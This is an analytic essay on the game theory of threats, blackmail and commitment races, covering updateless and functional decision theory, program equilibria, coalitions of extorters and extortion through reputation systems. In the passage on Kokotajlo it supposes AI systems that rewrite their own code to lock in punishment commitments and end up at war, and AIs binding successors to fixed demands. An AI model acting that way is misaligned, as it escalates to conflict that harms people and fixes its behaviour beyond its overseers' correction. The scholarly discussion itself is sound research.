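In his example, a man who is reliable at arithmetic has won prizes of $58 and $67, and he can collect them only if he marks the correct total on a multiple-choice test. He can truly say that if he is going to mark $130, the total is $130, but that gives him no reason to mark $130 in the hope of getting more money. A target makes the same mistake if it refuses so that its rival will have foreseen the refusal, when the rival has only worked out what targets in general do. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that a rival who simulates this particular target makes the second reading true as well. A threatener who relies on targets to foresee its commitment likewise needs them to simulate that particular threatener.

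The two sides also can't always count on reading each other. Gibbard imagines two robots playing ampeh, a Ghanaian game in which two girls jump and land on one foot. One player wins if the feet match, and the other wins if they don't. Each robot can see the other's whole program. If both could predict in time, both would always win, which is impossible, so at least one must fail to predict. The threat game isn't a pure contest like ampeh, so the proof doesn't carry over directly. But a threatener who runs out of time while reading the other side's program has to guess, and so commits without looking.

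Kokotajlo mainly worries that agents will make commitments too early, in ignorance of each other. He imagines two artificial general intelligences that think about game theory for a while and then modify themselves to punish anyone who bullies them. One counts any demand above the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains, as bullying. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. These formulas can disagree, so when the two meet years later, each finds the other's reasonable request intolerable and they end up at war, even though both meant only to resist threats.

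To the objection that capable agents wouldn't be so careless, Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early works on them before they have become wise. For example, he mentions a friend who, as a toddler, told her parents that she would hold her breath until they gave her candy, and who was lucky that she couldn't bind herself to it. Others may object that ruinous threats are rare among people, but he answers that software could make lifelong commitments just by altering its code, and could more easily prove that it had done so. He wasn't certain that the problem was a big one when he wrote the post, though in 2020 he added that it was among the most important things to think about.

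Another suggestion is to make every commitment conditional, so that a refuser leaves room for cases it hasn't thought of yet. Kokotajlo thinks this brings the problem back, because the agent still has to decide which exceptions to allow. While deciding, it may realise that some type of threatener will threaten it whatever it commits to. The dominance argument in the table then gives it a reason to make an exception for that type.

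### The price of learning about a rival

An agent might hope to stay out of the race by being *updateless*, which means following the policy that looked best before it received its present information. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains the idea with a bet. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks you for $100. If it lands tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Once you have seen heads, paying just costs you $100, but before the toss a policy of paying is worth $450 on average, so an updateless agent pays. Fiona reasons the same way when she refuses with the letter in her hand, because she follows the policy that was best before she knew she was one of the unlucky few.

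An updateless target seems to have no need to rush to commit, because when a threat comes, it can ask what it would have wanted to commit to earlier. But it must decide how much of its present knowledge to use in answering. If it takes into account that this threatener would have threatened it regardless, it concludes that it would have wanted to give in. If it instead sets aside nearly everything it knows, it is bound by whatever seemed sensible when it knew almost nothing.

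Soto thinks this is a real trade-off between learning and bargaining power. Information usually helps an agent choose well, but once its choice depends on what it learns about a rival, the rival can steer that choice by changing what there is to learn. In the table, the target who looks pays the threateners who don't look and no others. An agent may also learn what a rival will do just by thinking about the rival's incentives, so an agent that sees the danger has a reason to stop thinking and commit at once.

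Soto argues that an agent can't avoid being steered by learning everything and then deciding which facts to use, because that decision would also depend on what it had learned, and a rival could steer it too. He also argues that no rule for when to let one's choice depend on someone else's is safe for every agent, whatever its beliefs. Agents that start from different beliefs will disagree about when it is safe, and some of them will end up in conflict.

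DiGiovanni is mainly concerned with collisions between updateless agents. He grants that an updateless agent may avoid commitments that are simply foolish, such as those it makes because it hasn't thought of a fairer way to divide things. But when two updateless agents meet, each ignores what it knows about the other's demand, because using that knowledge would weaken its position. This puts them back in simultaneous Chicken, where daring is the better choice if you expect the other side to swerve. Nothing guarantees that their expectations are compatible, so both may dare.

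In the base game, two agents can end up with the worst outcome even if neither miscalculates, given what each believes. Suppose a threatener who looks passes as unconditional one time in four. The threatener believes that half of all targets refuse regardless. It expects to gain 2.5 by threatening regardless and 1.25 by looking, so it doesn't look. The target believes that one threatener in fifty is unconditional and that the rest look first. It expects to lose 1.8 by refusing regardless and 2.65 by looking, so it doesn't look either. When they meet, the target loses 90 and the threatener loses 5.

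DiGiovanni describes this as the difference between what is best *ex ante* (given what an agent knows when it chooses) and what turns out best *ex post*. The distinction comes up again in *CLR's safe Pareto improvements research agenda* (2026), from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs. In the agenda's example, two AIs can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource, but each takes a while to verify what the other has done, so both lock in the demand before either can see that the other has. When a reader objected that it isn't rational to threaten an agent that is known to have a suitable policy, the reply was that the threatener might have expected a different policy when it committed.

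### Closing the channel

A threatener can protect itself from a refusal policy by making sure it never learns of one. It might send its demand from an account it doesn't check, and set a machine to do the damage unless the money arrives. A target can also block communication. For example, a company can delete all messages from strangers unread, so that a stranger has no way to make a demand.

In Chicken, the corresponding move is to wear a blindfold. If you can't see whether I have thrown out my steering wheel, I have no reason to throw it out. When both drivers wear blindfolds, the race to commit stops, but they may still crash. If only one driver wears one, the other can see the blindfold and knows that its wearer will act on prior guesses whatever happens. The blindfold is then itself a commitment, and for a threatener it amounts to choosing the right-hand column of the table.

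Looking may also cost something. Morgan and Várdy (2013), in *The Fragility of Commitment*, study games in which a leader moves and a follower can pay to see the move before responding. They find that in many standard games, any cost of looking, however small, leaves both players with the payoffs they would get if the leader's move were invisible. The follower can work out what a rational leader has done, so it won't pay to confirm it. The leader knows the follower won't look, so its actual move can't influence the follower's response.

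Morgan and Várdy apply their result to competition between firms rather than to threats. If it carries over, the threat game again has two equilibria, and visible commitment no longer determines who wins. But they also find that commitment regains its value if players are less than fully rational, because a follower who thinks the leader may have made a mistake learns something by looking. Real threateners and targets make many mistakes, so looking is usually worth some trouble to them.

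Looking also requires the other party's cooperation. *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), a paper on training artificial agents to make commitments, notes that conditional commitments require agents to reveal their strategies or even their source code, which may be impractical, and that the agents' implementations of their commitments may be incompatible. Threatening or refusing regardless of the other side's strategy is attractive partly because neither policy requires the other side to disclose it.

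The 2025 post tried to show that blindness could be an advantage. If each side only has to commit before looking at its rival, both can think for as long as they like, commit, and then look. Each knows the other will be equally blind, so each has a reason to ask for about half. Suppose both ask for slightly too much, 51% of a pie, and their commitments include measured penalties for overreaching. Under the post's rule, each ends up with 47%. The loss is small, and the writer still thinks this part of the argument may hold.

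It helps less against threats. Two people dividing a pie can both see that an equal split is a natural compromise, but a target that was content before the threatener appeared thinks its fair payment is nothing. If it compromised by paying half, it would pay 5 to everyone who demanded 10.

### Should an early commitment pay at all?

In his reply to Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky says that commitment races happen only between agents who act "like idiots" when they meet someone who appears committed. In the Ultimatum game, one player proposes a division of $10 and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Yudkowsky argues that a sane responder refuses greedy proposals just often enough to make them unprofitable, no matter how early the proposer committed to being greedy. If all capable agents behave like this, they gain nothing by racing to commit. He is also suspicious of any theory in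 which the agent that did less thinking gets the larger share.

Kokotajlo agrees with most of this. An agent that turns down money because of how the offer came about isn't choosing purely by consequences, so it isn't the kind of agent he was describing. He expects truly rational agents to cope, but he worries that people may build AI systems on textbook theories of rational choice, or that a system may get caught in a race while it is still young and naive.

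DiGiovanni's more basic objection is that a policy of insisting on fair treatment solves the problem only if nearly every capable agent adopts it, or if the others choose their policies in response to it. He sees no good reason to rely on either. Agents who accept the same decision theory may still model a situation differently or notice different evidence, so they may not reach the same decisions. A rival may also ignore the fair agent's policy when choosing its own. The fair agent made its policy independent of its rival's to avoid exploitation, and the rival may have done the same.

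Yudkowsky expects so many capable agents to refuse that the share of refusers is far above two thirds, and at that level the table shows that threatening regardless loses money. DiGiovanni argues that a threatener has to estimate the share before it looks, and that an agent with unusual beliefs or values may rationally take the gamble. He doesn't claim that the share is low, and he thinks hawkish demands will probably not be the norm.

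Wei Dai, who devised updateless decision theory, doubts that Yudkowsky's answer amounts to a theory. He has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, and says that he and the others who worked on it seem to have got stuck in about the same place. Yudkowsky described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to generalise that reasoning, even informally. Dai finds it just as plausible that the solution is for everyone to race as cleverly as possible, or to mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky accepted that there is a structural problem he can't resolve. He had meant to describe properties a solution should have, and didn't claim to know how to derive one. His reply is a good description of a world in which threats don't pay, but it doesn't include an argument that a threatener must expect to live in that world.

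### What might favour one side

If the logic is symmetrical, something else has to decide between the equilibria. The payoffs are an obvious candidate. In the base game the unconditional threatener risks 5 to gain 10, while the refuser risks 90 to save 10, so the threatener can better afford to be wrong. Changing the numbers changes this. Threatening regardless pays only if the share of refusers is below

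demand / (demand + cost of doing the damage).

If the threatener lost 40 instead of 5 by doing the damage, one target in five refusing would be enough to remove the profit. Small demands are also the hardest to profit from without looking. A threatener who asks for 1 and loses 5 by doing the damage comes out ahead only if more than five targets in six pay. But a target has the most trouble justifying a refusal when the demand is small, as the accuracy condition showed.

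DiGiovanni points to another asymmetry, which is that more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand than a greedy one. Agents that make greedy demands therefore get into more conflicts, and evolution tends to favour creatures that care about fairness for its own sake. He doubts that this settles the matter for AIs, whose values might differ greatly from ours. The agents most likely to make unconditional threats are those with little to lose from a fight.

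Kokotajlo makes a similar argument from how agents originate. Threatening regardless looks attractive if you expect to meet cowards, but it wastes resources if many of the agents you meet have defences against exploitation. He thinks most will, since few agents start out deciding purely by consequences. People have inherited anger and a sense of justice, and have learned norms about oaths and bullying from their cultures. Wei Dai is less convinced by the human example, noting that governments negotiate with terrorists fairly often and that the heroes of popular films keep giving in to threats. If AI systems learn how to bargain from people, they may also learn to give in.

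Selection could favor either fully updateless agents or agents that keep learning. Soto compares a fully updateless agent to a gambler who stakes everything on his first impression of the odds. Such an agent wins heavily when its rivals are timid and is badly hurt when they aren't. Agents that keep learning avoid those disasters and may last longer, but they keep giving up resources to whoever committed before them. Soto regards the outcome as unclear, and the table gives no reason to be more confident. Under the table's original convention, targets who look do better than refusers as long as any unconditional threateners are present, which reduces the number of refusers, whose presence makes threats unprofitable.

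Agents could also agree on a tie-breaking rule. *Boomerang*, a proposal for shared commitment infrastructure, would often make whoever committed later give way. Commitments would be tentative at first, so that everyone had time to check for clashes before they became final. According to the proposal, rewarding the earlier party would by itself start new races, so further rules are needed to control them. It describes getting the infrastructure to adopt such a protocol as the biggest challenge. A target could benefit by registering a refusal policy long before any particular threatener turned up. But a threatener could register early too, and one who expected to lose under the rule would have little reason to join.

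Soto suggests that a rival could weaken any of these advantages by checking which policy the target has and punishing it for having the wrong one, rather than taking the policy as fixed and working around it. The target would then have done better to choose another policy.

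## Can rivals punish an agent for having the policy, alone or together?

Soto made this suggestion in reply to Yudkowsky, who had said he would reject greedy splits of $10 just often enough to make them unprofitable. Yudkowsky's procedure defines a fair split as $5 each. Soto imagines a rival with a different notion of fairness who reads the procedure, finds the $5 figure, and punishes Yudkowsky more heavily the further that figure is from the rival's own. If Yudkowsky chose whichever policy earned him the most against this rival, he would switch to the rival's figure.

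In the base game, such a rival reads the target's policy before making any demand. It damages targets that refuse threats and asks the others for 10, so a refuser loses 90 and a payer loses 10. A threatener that ignores the target's policy and threatens regardless produces the same payoffs. Soto's rival, however, damages a refuser because it knows the refuser won't pay, so a refuser gains nothing by making its policy easier to read.

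The rival loses 5 each time it punishes a refuser and gets nothing back from that refuser. It profits only if fear of punishment makes enough targets give up the policy beforehand, which with these numbers means more than one in three. The punishment therefore works like any other threat, except that the rival is demanding that the target give up its policy of refusing threats. A target can refuse that demand too, by keeping the policy no matter how it is punished for having it.

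Soto finds it unclear whether Yudkowsky or the punisher has the stronger argument, since each is trying to shape the other's incentives. Yudkowsky answered that capable agents won't play a game in which the more sophisticated player gets $9. He would refuse, and no amount of sophistication in his opponent would change that. Soto replied that the refuser still loses the dollar it could have had. He also thinks that a rule against rewarding sophistication is itself a notion of fairness. He finds it more appealing than the punisher's reasoning, but sees no reason to expect most capable agents to share it.

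### Rivals who want the refuser to lose

One critic of FDT said online that he would blackmail agents for using FDT, whether or not they paid. He wanted them either to lose or to abandon FDT, so he didn't need their money. If they paid, he would win, and if they refused, their losses would make the theory look stupid.

The theory's defenders replied that it matters how he came to want this. If he adopted the aim to frighten FDT agents into paying, it is an indirect threat, and they ignore it as they do other threats. If he really enjoys their losses, he is giving a warning. Suppose he values a refuser's loss at *v* in the base game, so that doing the damage brings him *v* − 5. If *v* is above 5, a refusal no longer deters him. If *v* is between 5 and 15, he would still prefer the payment of 10, so the target should pay, and the defenders accepted that an FDT agent would. If *v* is above 15,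 a payment of 10 won't stop him.

One defender also asked what the critic would be punishing. An agent could keep some other decision theory in its code, never run it, and do whatever FDT recommends. If the critic punishes only agents whose code consists entirely of FDT, this agent escapes with almost no change to its code. If he punishes the behaviour, the agent has to behave differently to escape. A rival can distinguish two programs that always act alike by reading their code, but not by simulating them. Cooper and colleagues count this limit as an advantage of simulation-based programs, since a trivial difference in wording then causes no conflict. But it does little to help a refuser, because a rival can discover the refusal by simulating a threat.

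### Newcomb's Revenge

Schwarz gives an example, based on Newcomb's Problem, in which a predictor penalises the disposition that FDT recommends. In Newcomb's Problem, the standard puzzle about predictors, an agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, and has left it empty otherwise. FDT agents take only the opaque box, for much the same reason that Fiona refuses to pay, and usually leave with $1,000,000. CDT agents take both and usually leave with $1,000.

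In "Newcomb's Revenge", a case from Schwarz's *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, a demon predicts what the agent would do in the original Newcomb's Problem. The demon leaves the opaque box empty if the agent would take one box there, and puts in $1,000,000 if the agent would take both. Everyone facing the demon's boxes should take both, and an FDT agent does. It gets $1,000 because it would take one box in the original problem, while an agent that would take both there gets $1,001,000.

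Schwarz thinks the new case is no more far-fetched than the old one, and no less fair, since both predictors favour people with a certain disposition. The two cases differ under Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of a fair problem, because the demon rewards what the agent would do in a different situation. But that definition only identifies the problems in which they claim FDT does well, and gives no reason to expect such problems to be more common than others. One reader objected that people judge each other's characters all the time and offer more to those they trust, whereas vengeful demons are rare. Schwarz wondered how much this argument for FDT depends on assuming that people care only about things like money or pleasure, when they also care about integrity, their reputation and punishing unfair offers.

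Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any procedure does badly against a rival who punishes agents for having it. This is true of refusing, paying and looking first, so the mere possibility of such a rival is not an objection to refusal in particular. How much these rivals matter depends on how common they are.

Suppose a share *f* of rivals are punishers, who damage refusers and leave payers alone, while the rest threaten only targets that would pay. A refuser loses 90*f* on average and a payer loses 10(1 − *f*), so refusing is better when *f* is below one tenth. Schwarz says that without more information about the world, nobody can tell which demon they are more likely to meet. With threats we have some information, because a punisher spends 5 to damage a refuser, while a threatener saves that 5 by leaving the refuser alone. So punishers should be rare unless they enjoy doing the damage or someone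 else rewards them for it.

### Making an example of a refuser

Punishing one target can make others obey. *Blackmail, continued*, an online post, illustrates this with prosecutors in the United States, who are often accused of piling on charges so that defendants will plead guilty to something smaller. Whether a lawful charge counts as a threat is a separate question. For this to work, prosecutors occasionally need someone to turn down the offer, go to trial and receive an enormous sentence. A defendant who announces in advance that he will refuse every deal makes himself a candidate for that sentence.

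In the base game, the threatener loses 5 by damaging a known refuser. If seeing this persuades just one other target to pay 10 when it would otherwise have refused, the threatener gains 5 overall.

The post accepts that making an example of a refuser would have no effect if everyone were rational and could read everyone else's mind, because each target would already know what the threatener would do to it. In the comments, a reader inferred that a threatener who spares a refuser may lead other targets to think it would spare them too. A refuser is therefore safe only if the threatener recognises its policy and the other targets understand why it was spared. The usual argument for refusal covers only what the threatener knows.

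### What a group of rivals can enforce

Game theorists use the name "folk theorem" for results showing that players who can punish each other can sustain a very wide range of outcomes. In a program game, the limit is each player's punishment floor, the lowest payoff to which the others can hold a player that does its best against them. For player *i*, with payoff *u*ᵢ, the floor is

min (over the others' strategies) of max (over *i*'s own actions) of *u*ᵢ.

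Cooper and colleagues state Tennenholtz's theorem for any number of players. According to the theorem, a set of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium exactly when the players can produce it by each choosing a strategy independently and nobody gets less than their floor.

The proof extends the program for the Prisoner's Dilemma that cooperates only with copies of itself. The players agree on an outcome, and each submits a program that plays its part if all the others have submitted the agreed programs. If one player has submitted something else, the remaining programs play whatever holds that player to its floor. Since everyone gets at least their floor under the agreement, nobody gains by leaving it. Also, no equilibrium can give a player less than its floor, because it could switch to a program that secured the floor. Fortnow (2008) notes in *Program Equilibria and Discounted Computation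 Time* that Tennenholtz allowed only "loop-free" programs to make sure that they finish running.

*A commitment folk theorem* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues, 2010) proves a broader result for two players who use conditional commitments of any sort. Such commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each advertise that they will undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices fits both advertisements. The paper avoids this by making each commitment respond to the other side's *commitment*, rather than to the price or action it produces.

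Their players can also run a lottery together. In one of their games, each player fights or relinquishes. A player who fights gets 10 if the other relinquishes and 2 if the other also fights. A player who relinquishes gets nothing. If the players randomise separately, the best equal outcome is 3⅛ each. If they toss a shared coin to decide who relinquishes, each gets 5 on average. They can do this without trusting anyone to toss the coin. Each player picks a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines who relinquishes. Neither can bias the result as long as the other picks at random.

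Kalai and colleagues extend the result to more players by letting the punishers run such a lottery among themselves, which can lower the refuser's floor. Suppose a target hides on the left or the right, and two rivals do 60 damage if they both strike where it is hiding. If each rival tosses its own coin to choose a side, they both hit the target's side one time in four, and the target loses 15 on average. If they share a coin, they hit it half the time, and the target loses 30 on average.

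Kalai and colleagues call their commitments voluntary because every player may decline to commit and play the original game. But in the equilibria they construct, a player who declines faces the same punishment as one who makes the wrong commitment. Private information doesn't necessarily protect a player either. *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* proves a similar theorem for players with private information, in which the others punish a deviator and withhold their own information from it.

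### Three rivals and one target

Suppose a target holds 100, and each of three rivals can destroy 30 of it at a loss of 5 to itself. The target's punishment floor is 70 against one rival and 10 against all three. The rivals can't harm each other, so each rival's floor is 0, which it gets by doing nothing.

| What happens | Target | Each rival |
|---|---|---|
| The target pays nothing and nobody destroys anything | 100 | 0 |
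| The target pays 20 to each rival | 40 | +20 |
| The target refuses and all three punish it | 10 | −5 |

In one program equilibrium, the target pays each rival 20. The rivals' programs leave the target alone if its program pays, and destroy everything they can if it doesn't. If the target switches to refusing, it gets 10 instead of 40. The target's program pays only rivals that have submitted the agreed program, so a rival that submits a different one loses its 20.

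Paying nothing is an equilibrium as well. The target's program never pays, whatever it reads, and the rivals' programs never destroy anything. The target already keeps all 100, and a rival that switched to destroying would lose 5 and gain nothing. The three rivals can also enforce any other set of payments adding up to 90 or less, and the theorem gives no reason to expect one rather than another.

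Groups can't upset either equilibrium by switching programs together. If the target pays nobody, the rivals can't get anything by switching, even if all three do it at once. If the target pays everyone, it could switch together with one rival, but the other two would then destroy 60, leaving the pair 40 to share instead of the 60 they had before.

With these numbers, the rivals could get 20 each without a coalition, because each could tell the target to pay 20 or lose 30, and the target would pay all of them. A coalition lets a rival demand more than the damage it can do alone. If one rival demands 60 by itself, the target would rather lose 30 than pay. But if the other two will join in the punishment, the target would lose 90 by refusing, so it pays the 60. The other two rivals get nothing, but this is still an equilibrium because the target doesn't refuse, so they never have to spend their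 5.

The target keeps its 100, however, if it fixes its refusal first and the rivals see it before they choose their programs. Each rival then gets −5 by destroying and 0 by doing nothing, so it does nothing. Even a united coalition would lose 15 by punishing. Programs being able to read each other isn't enough to protect the target. In the paying equilibrium, the rivals' programs read the refusal, but their designers have already written them to punish it. As in the commitment race with fewer players, the target needs the designers to see its policy while they can still write programs that don't punish refusal.

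If rivals have to commit without seeing the policy, they must guess what share of targets refuse. They gain 60 from each target that pays and lose 15 on each that refuses, so they profit only if fewer than four in five targets refuse.

### Will the coalition hold together?

In the paying equilibrium, the rivals never carry out the punishment, so they lose nothing by threatening it. When they meet a refuser, each loses 5 by punishing it and would prefer to leave that to the others. If one rival doesn't punish, the refuser ends up with 40 instead of 10, the same as if it had paid all three.

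Readable programs can deter a rival from planning to spare a refuser. If the rival's program wouldn't punish refusal, the target's program can read this and won't pay that rival, so the target ends up enforcing discipline among its own extorters. A refuser can't do this because it pays nobody and has no payment to withhold. If the rivals decide what to do only after they meet the refuser, they need some other penalty for sparing it, which must be larger than 5 and which someone must be willing to impose.

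Celik and Peters, in *Reciprocal Relationships and Mechanism Design*, study agreements without such punishments. In their model, if one firm stays out of a cartel, another can't cut its own price to zero just to hurt the holdout, because every firm does what is best for itself once the agreement fails. Under the same rule, the three rivals would leave a refuser alone, and it would keep its 100. The coalition is therefore dangerous only if its members can bind themselves to act against their own interests later.

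The rivals also have to agree on which of the many equilibria to play. Kalai and colleagues compare this to an estate agent's office full of contracts, where a sale goes through only if the buyer and seller sign the same one. They find it hard to imagine the two choosing the same contract without talking first, but think it fairly likely if they can talk, even if nothing they say is binding. The target has to pick the same equilibrium too, or it can be punished even though it is willing to pay. If the rivals have settled on 20 each and the target's program offers 15, their programs count this as a deviation and destroy 90.

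Programs that compare texts are especially prone to such accidents. Programs that simulate each other are less so, but they have trouble working out whom to punish. In a game that Cooper and colleagues describe, players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives all three players 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from one of them and give it to the other. If player 1 runs a simulation and sees player 2 defect, player 2 may have defected first, or may be punishing a defection by player 3 in a simulation of its own. To find out, player 1 would have to simulate both, but if every program does that, each simulation sets off nearly two more and the process never ends.

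They solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program uses the sequence to place itself at some step of an imaginary repeated game and simulates the others only at earlier steps, so the simulations eventually stop. With shared randomness, these programs can reach any outcome that leaves every player strictly above its floor. Without it, no simulation-based program can reach every outcome in Tennenholtz's theorem, except in games where each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action. The three-rival game is one of these, so its rivals could coordinate by simulation without shared randomness.

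A coalition of programs that communicate beforehand and can't be rewritten is thus a serious danger to a refuser. People who can change their minds find it much harder to sustain such a coalition, at least when punishing leaves them worse off and they expect no later benefit from it.

### Targets can combine too

Readers of *Blackmail, continued* suggested that targets could set up a mutual fund against blackmail. Suppose ten targets each face a demand for 10, and the threatener has the resources to carry out its threat against only one of them. If they all refuse and share the victim's loss of 90, each loses 9 instead of 10. With only nine targets, they would break even, and with eight, they would do better to pay. The fund also fails if the threatener has the resources to damage more than one member, unless the members' refusals make the threatener give up first.

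The fund's members need to be numerous or easy to recognise. One reader thought ten refusers among a thousand ordinary targets would remain vulnerable, because a threatener that profits from the thousand has no reason to change its methods for ten. Another replied that ten would be enough if the threatener could pick them out and the rest knew that it could. A third suggested that members should find whoever would lose least by refusing and reward them for it, even if that person wouldn't normally refuse threats.

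Plea bargaining shows how much targets might gain by refusing together and why they rarely do. One reader had seen estimates that 90% or more of cases in the United States end in a plea bargain, and argued that the courts couldn't handle ten or twenty times as many trials. If all the defendants in a district refused a deal, prosecutors would have to drop most of the cases. The reader remembered hearing about an attempt to organise this but couldn't find out what had happened, and guessed that it had failed because each defendant does better by taking a deal while the others hold out. This is close to a Prisoner's Dilemma, so defendants who could submit programs could use Tennenholtz's solution and refuse only if the others' programs were identical to their own, the same kind of conditional commitment that helps rivals combine.

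A wider community can also punish the threateners. Kokotajlo observes that most people would probably pay a ransom for someone they love, but kidnapping is uncommon in most countries because governments suppress it. He also expects that everyone may gang up in advance on agents who bully others. If a community catches half of all threateners, a fine of just over 20 protects even targets who always pay, because a threatener can gain only 10. At the same rate of detection, Schelling's fine on people who pay has to be above 160. It is therefore better to fine threateners if the community can reach them, but it may have to fine payers when the threateners are abroad or anonymous.

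### When the punishment becomes the threat

A community that punishes wrongdoers usually relies on reports to identify them. Anyone who can make a report can also threaten to make a false one. *The Use and Misuse of Coordinated Punishments* (Barron and Guo, 2020) studies how such threats affect cooperation.

In their model, a "principal", such as an employer, deals with a long series of workers, each of them once. A worker chooses how hard to work, and the employer then chooses what to pay him. Other workers see none of this, but the worker can send them a message afterwards. If workers report honestly, a bad report leads all later workers to stop making an effort, so the employer pays those who have worked. The employer can then induce any effort, up to the efficient level, for which *c*(*e*) ≤ δ*e*, where *e* is the value of the work to the employer, *c*(*e*) is its cost to the worker,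 and δ is the weight the employer gives to the next period relative to this one.

Now suppose each worker tells the employer in advance which message he will send after each possible payment, and always does as he said. Barron and Guo prove that in every equilibrium, nobody works and nobody gets paid. Suppose working costs a worker 4 and the employer would pay 5 to avoid a bad report. If he works and she pays him 5, he makes 1. If he instead does nothing and threatens to report her unless she pays 4.99, she pays and he keeps all of it. Every worker sees this and stops working. The employer then has no future cooperation to lose, so a bad report can't hurt her and she stops paying.

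Barron and Guo explain the collapse in terms of a worker's *leverage*, the largest loss he can cause the employer by choosing one message rather than another. He can extort any sum below his leverage, which is the same whether or not he has worked.

A refusal policy is less useful here than it was in the base game. A threatener there loses 5 by doing the damage, but a worker here loses nothing by sending a bad report, since other people do the punishing for him. In Parfit's terms, he is giving a warning. The employer would struggle to become known for paying workers and refusing shirkers, because later workers see only the messages, and a bad report looks the same whether she refused an extortionist or cheated someone who worked hard. Barron and Guo also examine versions of the model in which the employer can send messages or commit to threats of her own, and others that change who can say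 what. Extortion still undermines cooperation in most of these versions.

Online reviews have worked much like this. Some Airbnb hosts changed guests' accommodation at the last minute, then wrote scathing reviews of anyone who asked for a refund. In eBay's early days, sellers threatened to leave bad reviews for buyers who complained. A 2016 study by Klein, Lambertz and Stahl found that these threats reduced sellers' effort and buyers' satisfaction.

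Barron and Guo argue that the remedy is to give more leverage to people who have worked. One way is to investigate the workers. Suppose an investigation clears 80% of those who worked and 20% of those who didn't, and other workers ignore reports from anyone it doesn't clear. If a report that counts would cost the employer *R*, someone who has worked can get 0.8*R* out of her on average, and a shirker can get 0.2*R*. Working costs 4, so the difference of 0.6*R* must be at least 4, which means *R* must be at least 6.7. At that minimum, someone who works gets about 5.3, or 1.3 more than his effort cost him. The employer has to pay this extra because shirkers can still extort 1.3. Workers therefore prefer an investigation that clears a lot of shirkers.

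Investigating the employer usually doesn't help, because it can show whether she paid the worker but not whether the worker deserved to be paid. Barron and Guo find exceptions only under strict conditions, and even then the workers must sometimes punish an employer who has done nothing wrong.

A continuing relationship between the employer and each worker can also help. Suppose the relationship is worth *D* more to each of them when it goes well than when it goes badly. They can let it go badly if the employer cheats someone who worked, which adds *D* to that worker's leverage. They can also let it go badly if she gives in to a shirker, which takes *D* off the shirker's leverage because she now has a reason to refuse him. Someone who worked can therefore have up to 2*D* more leverage than a shirker. A shirker can also lose *D* directly when the relationship goes badly, so they can sustain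 effort that costs the worker up to 3*D*. Penalising the employer for giving in works like Schelling's fine on people who pay blackmailers, except that she and the worker can impose the penalty without the community finding out about the payment.

The problem persists when relationships are weak. At the General Motors plant in Fremont, California, in the 1980s, workers threatened to file grievances to get away with absenteeism and taking drugs during working hours. Productivity fell so low that the plant closed. In an earlier draft with the same title, Barron and Guo (2019) add that Toyota later helped to reopen the plant, kept almost all of the workforce and achieved much higher productivity. That suggests the trouble lay in how the plant was run, although Toyota changed too many things at once for this to test the model.

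The collapse is complete only if threatening costs nothing and every worker is willing to do it. When Barron and Guo give workers different costs of committing to a threat, some extort and others work. The employer then does best with milder collective punishments than she would want if nobody extorted. Harsher ones would induce more effort from those who work, but would also tempt more workers into extortion and increase the amount each extortionist could demand. Extortionists also harm the other workers, because an employer who expects to lose money to extortion gains less from keeping the workers' goodwill and so will pay less to avoid a bad report.

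Communities that punish people for making threats, or for paying those who make them, face the same difficulty, because people can use false accusations of either to extort money. To deter false accusations, these communities need to investigate whether the accuser had a fair claim, so they need a way to tell a threat from a legitimate demand.

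## Which demands count as threats, and can a rival design around the rule?

A single refuser needs such a test as much as a community does. Someone who refused every demand that came with an unpleasant alternative would stop paying the mortgage and lose the house. The refusal wouldn't deter lenders from repossessing, because they do it to get their money back.

To decide whether a declaration is a threat, a refuser could ask whether carrying it out would leave the speaker worse off, whether the speaker would carry it out even if it couldn't change anyone's behaviour, or whether it would leave the target worse off than some baseline. These tests give the same result for a boulder rolling down a hill, which demands nothing and which everyone should dodge, but different results for lenders, tax authorities, criminal courts and unions.

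### Does carrying it out cost the speaker?

On Parfit's definition, a declaration is a threat only if carrying it out would be bad for the speaker too. Suppose a borrower stops paying. The lender can sell the house for 200, or let him stay and get nothing, so "Pay or we take the house" is a warning. Then house prices collapse. A sale would now bring in only 60, while the borrower could still manage reduced payments worth 90. Selling would leave the lender 30 worse off than accepting the reduced payments, so its demand for full payment has become a threat, even though the contract and the letter are the same. A borrower who refused all threats would therefore need to keep track of house prices to know which demands to refuse.

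A tax authority that spends 50 to recover 10 loses 40 on the case, which makes its demand a threat. If the prosecution frightens five other people into paying 10 each, the authority comes out 10 ahead, and the demand looks like a warning. But a blackmailer can gain in the same way by punishing someone who refuses. A rule that counts the blackmailer's demand as a threat therefore has to exclude gains from frightening other people, and under that rule the tax demand is a threat too.

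A state that jails a burglar purely to deter other burglars also loses money on him. If he would otherwise keep burgling, jailing him may be worth the expense even if it deters nobody, and in that case the prospect of jail is a warning rather than a threat.

A union that says it will strike is making a threat unless its members have equally good jobs to go to, because in a strike the workers lose wages and the firm loses output. The firm's reply, "Work for what we offer or don't work", has the same form, because the firm also loses if they stay away. If each side counts the other's demand as a threat and neither gives in to threats, they never agree on a wage.

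The refuser also has to measure the speaker's loss against never having made the demand. If a threatener will forfeit a large enough deposit by backing down, it prefers to do the damage after a refusal, so its declaration looks like a warning. But doing the damage still leaves it 5 worse off than if it had never made the demand. If the refuser compared only the options left after a refusal, any threatener could turn its threat into a warning by giving itself a reason to carry it out.

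### Would the speaker do it anyway?

Another way to sort demands is to ask what would happen if the target couldn't hear them. Suppose a company tells a supplier to cut its prices by 5% or lose the contract. If a competitor is already 5% cheaper, the company will leave whether or not the supplier hears the demand, so the supplier is glad to know. If the company only wants a better deal, it has no reason to leave a supplier that never heard the demand, so the supplier would have been better off not hearing it.

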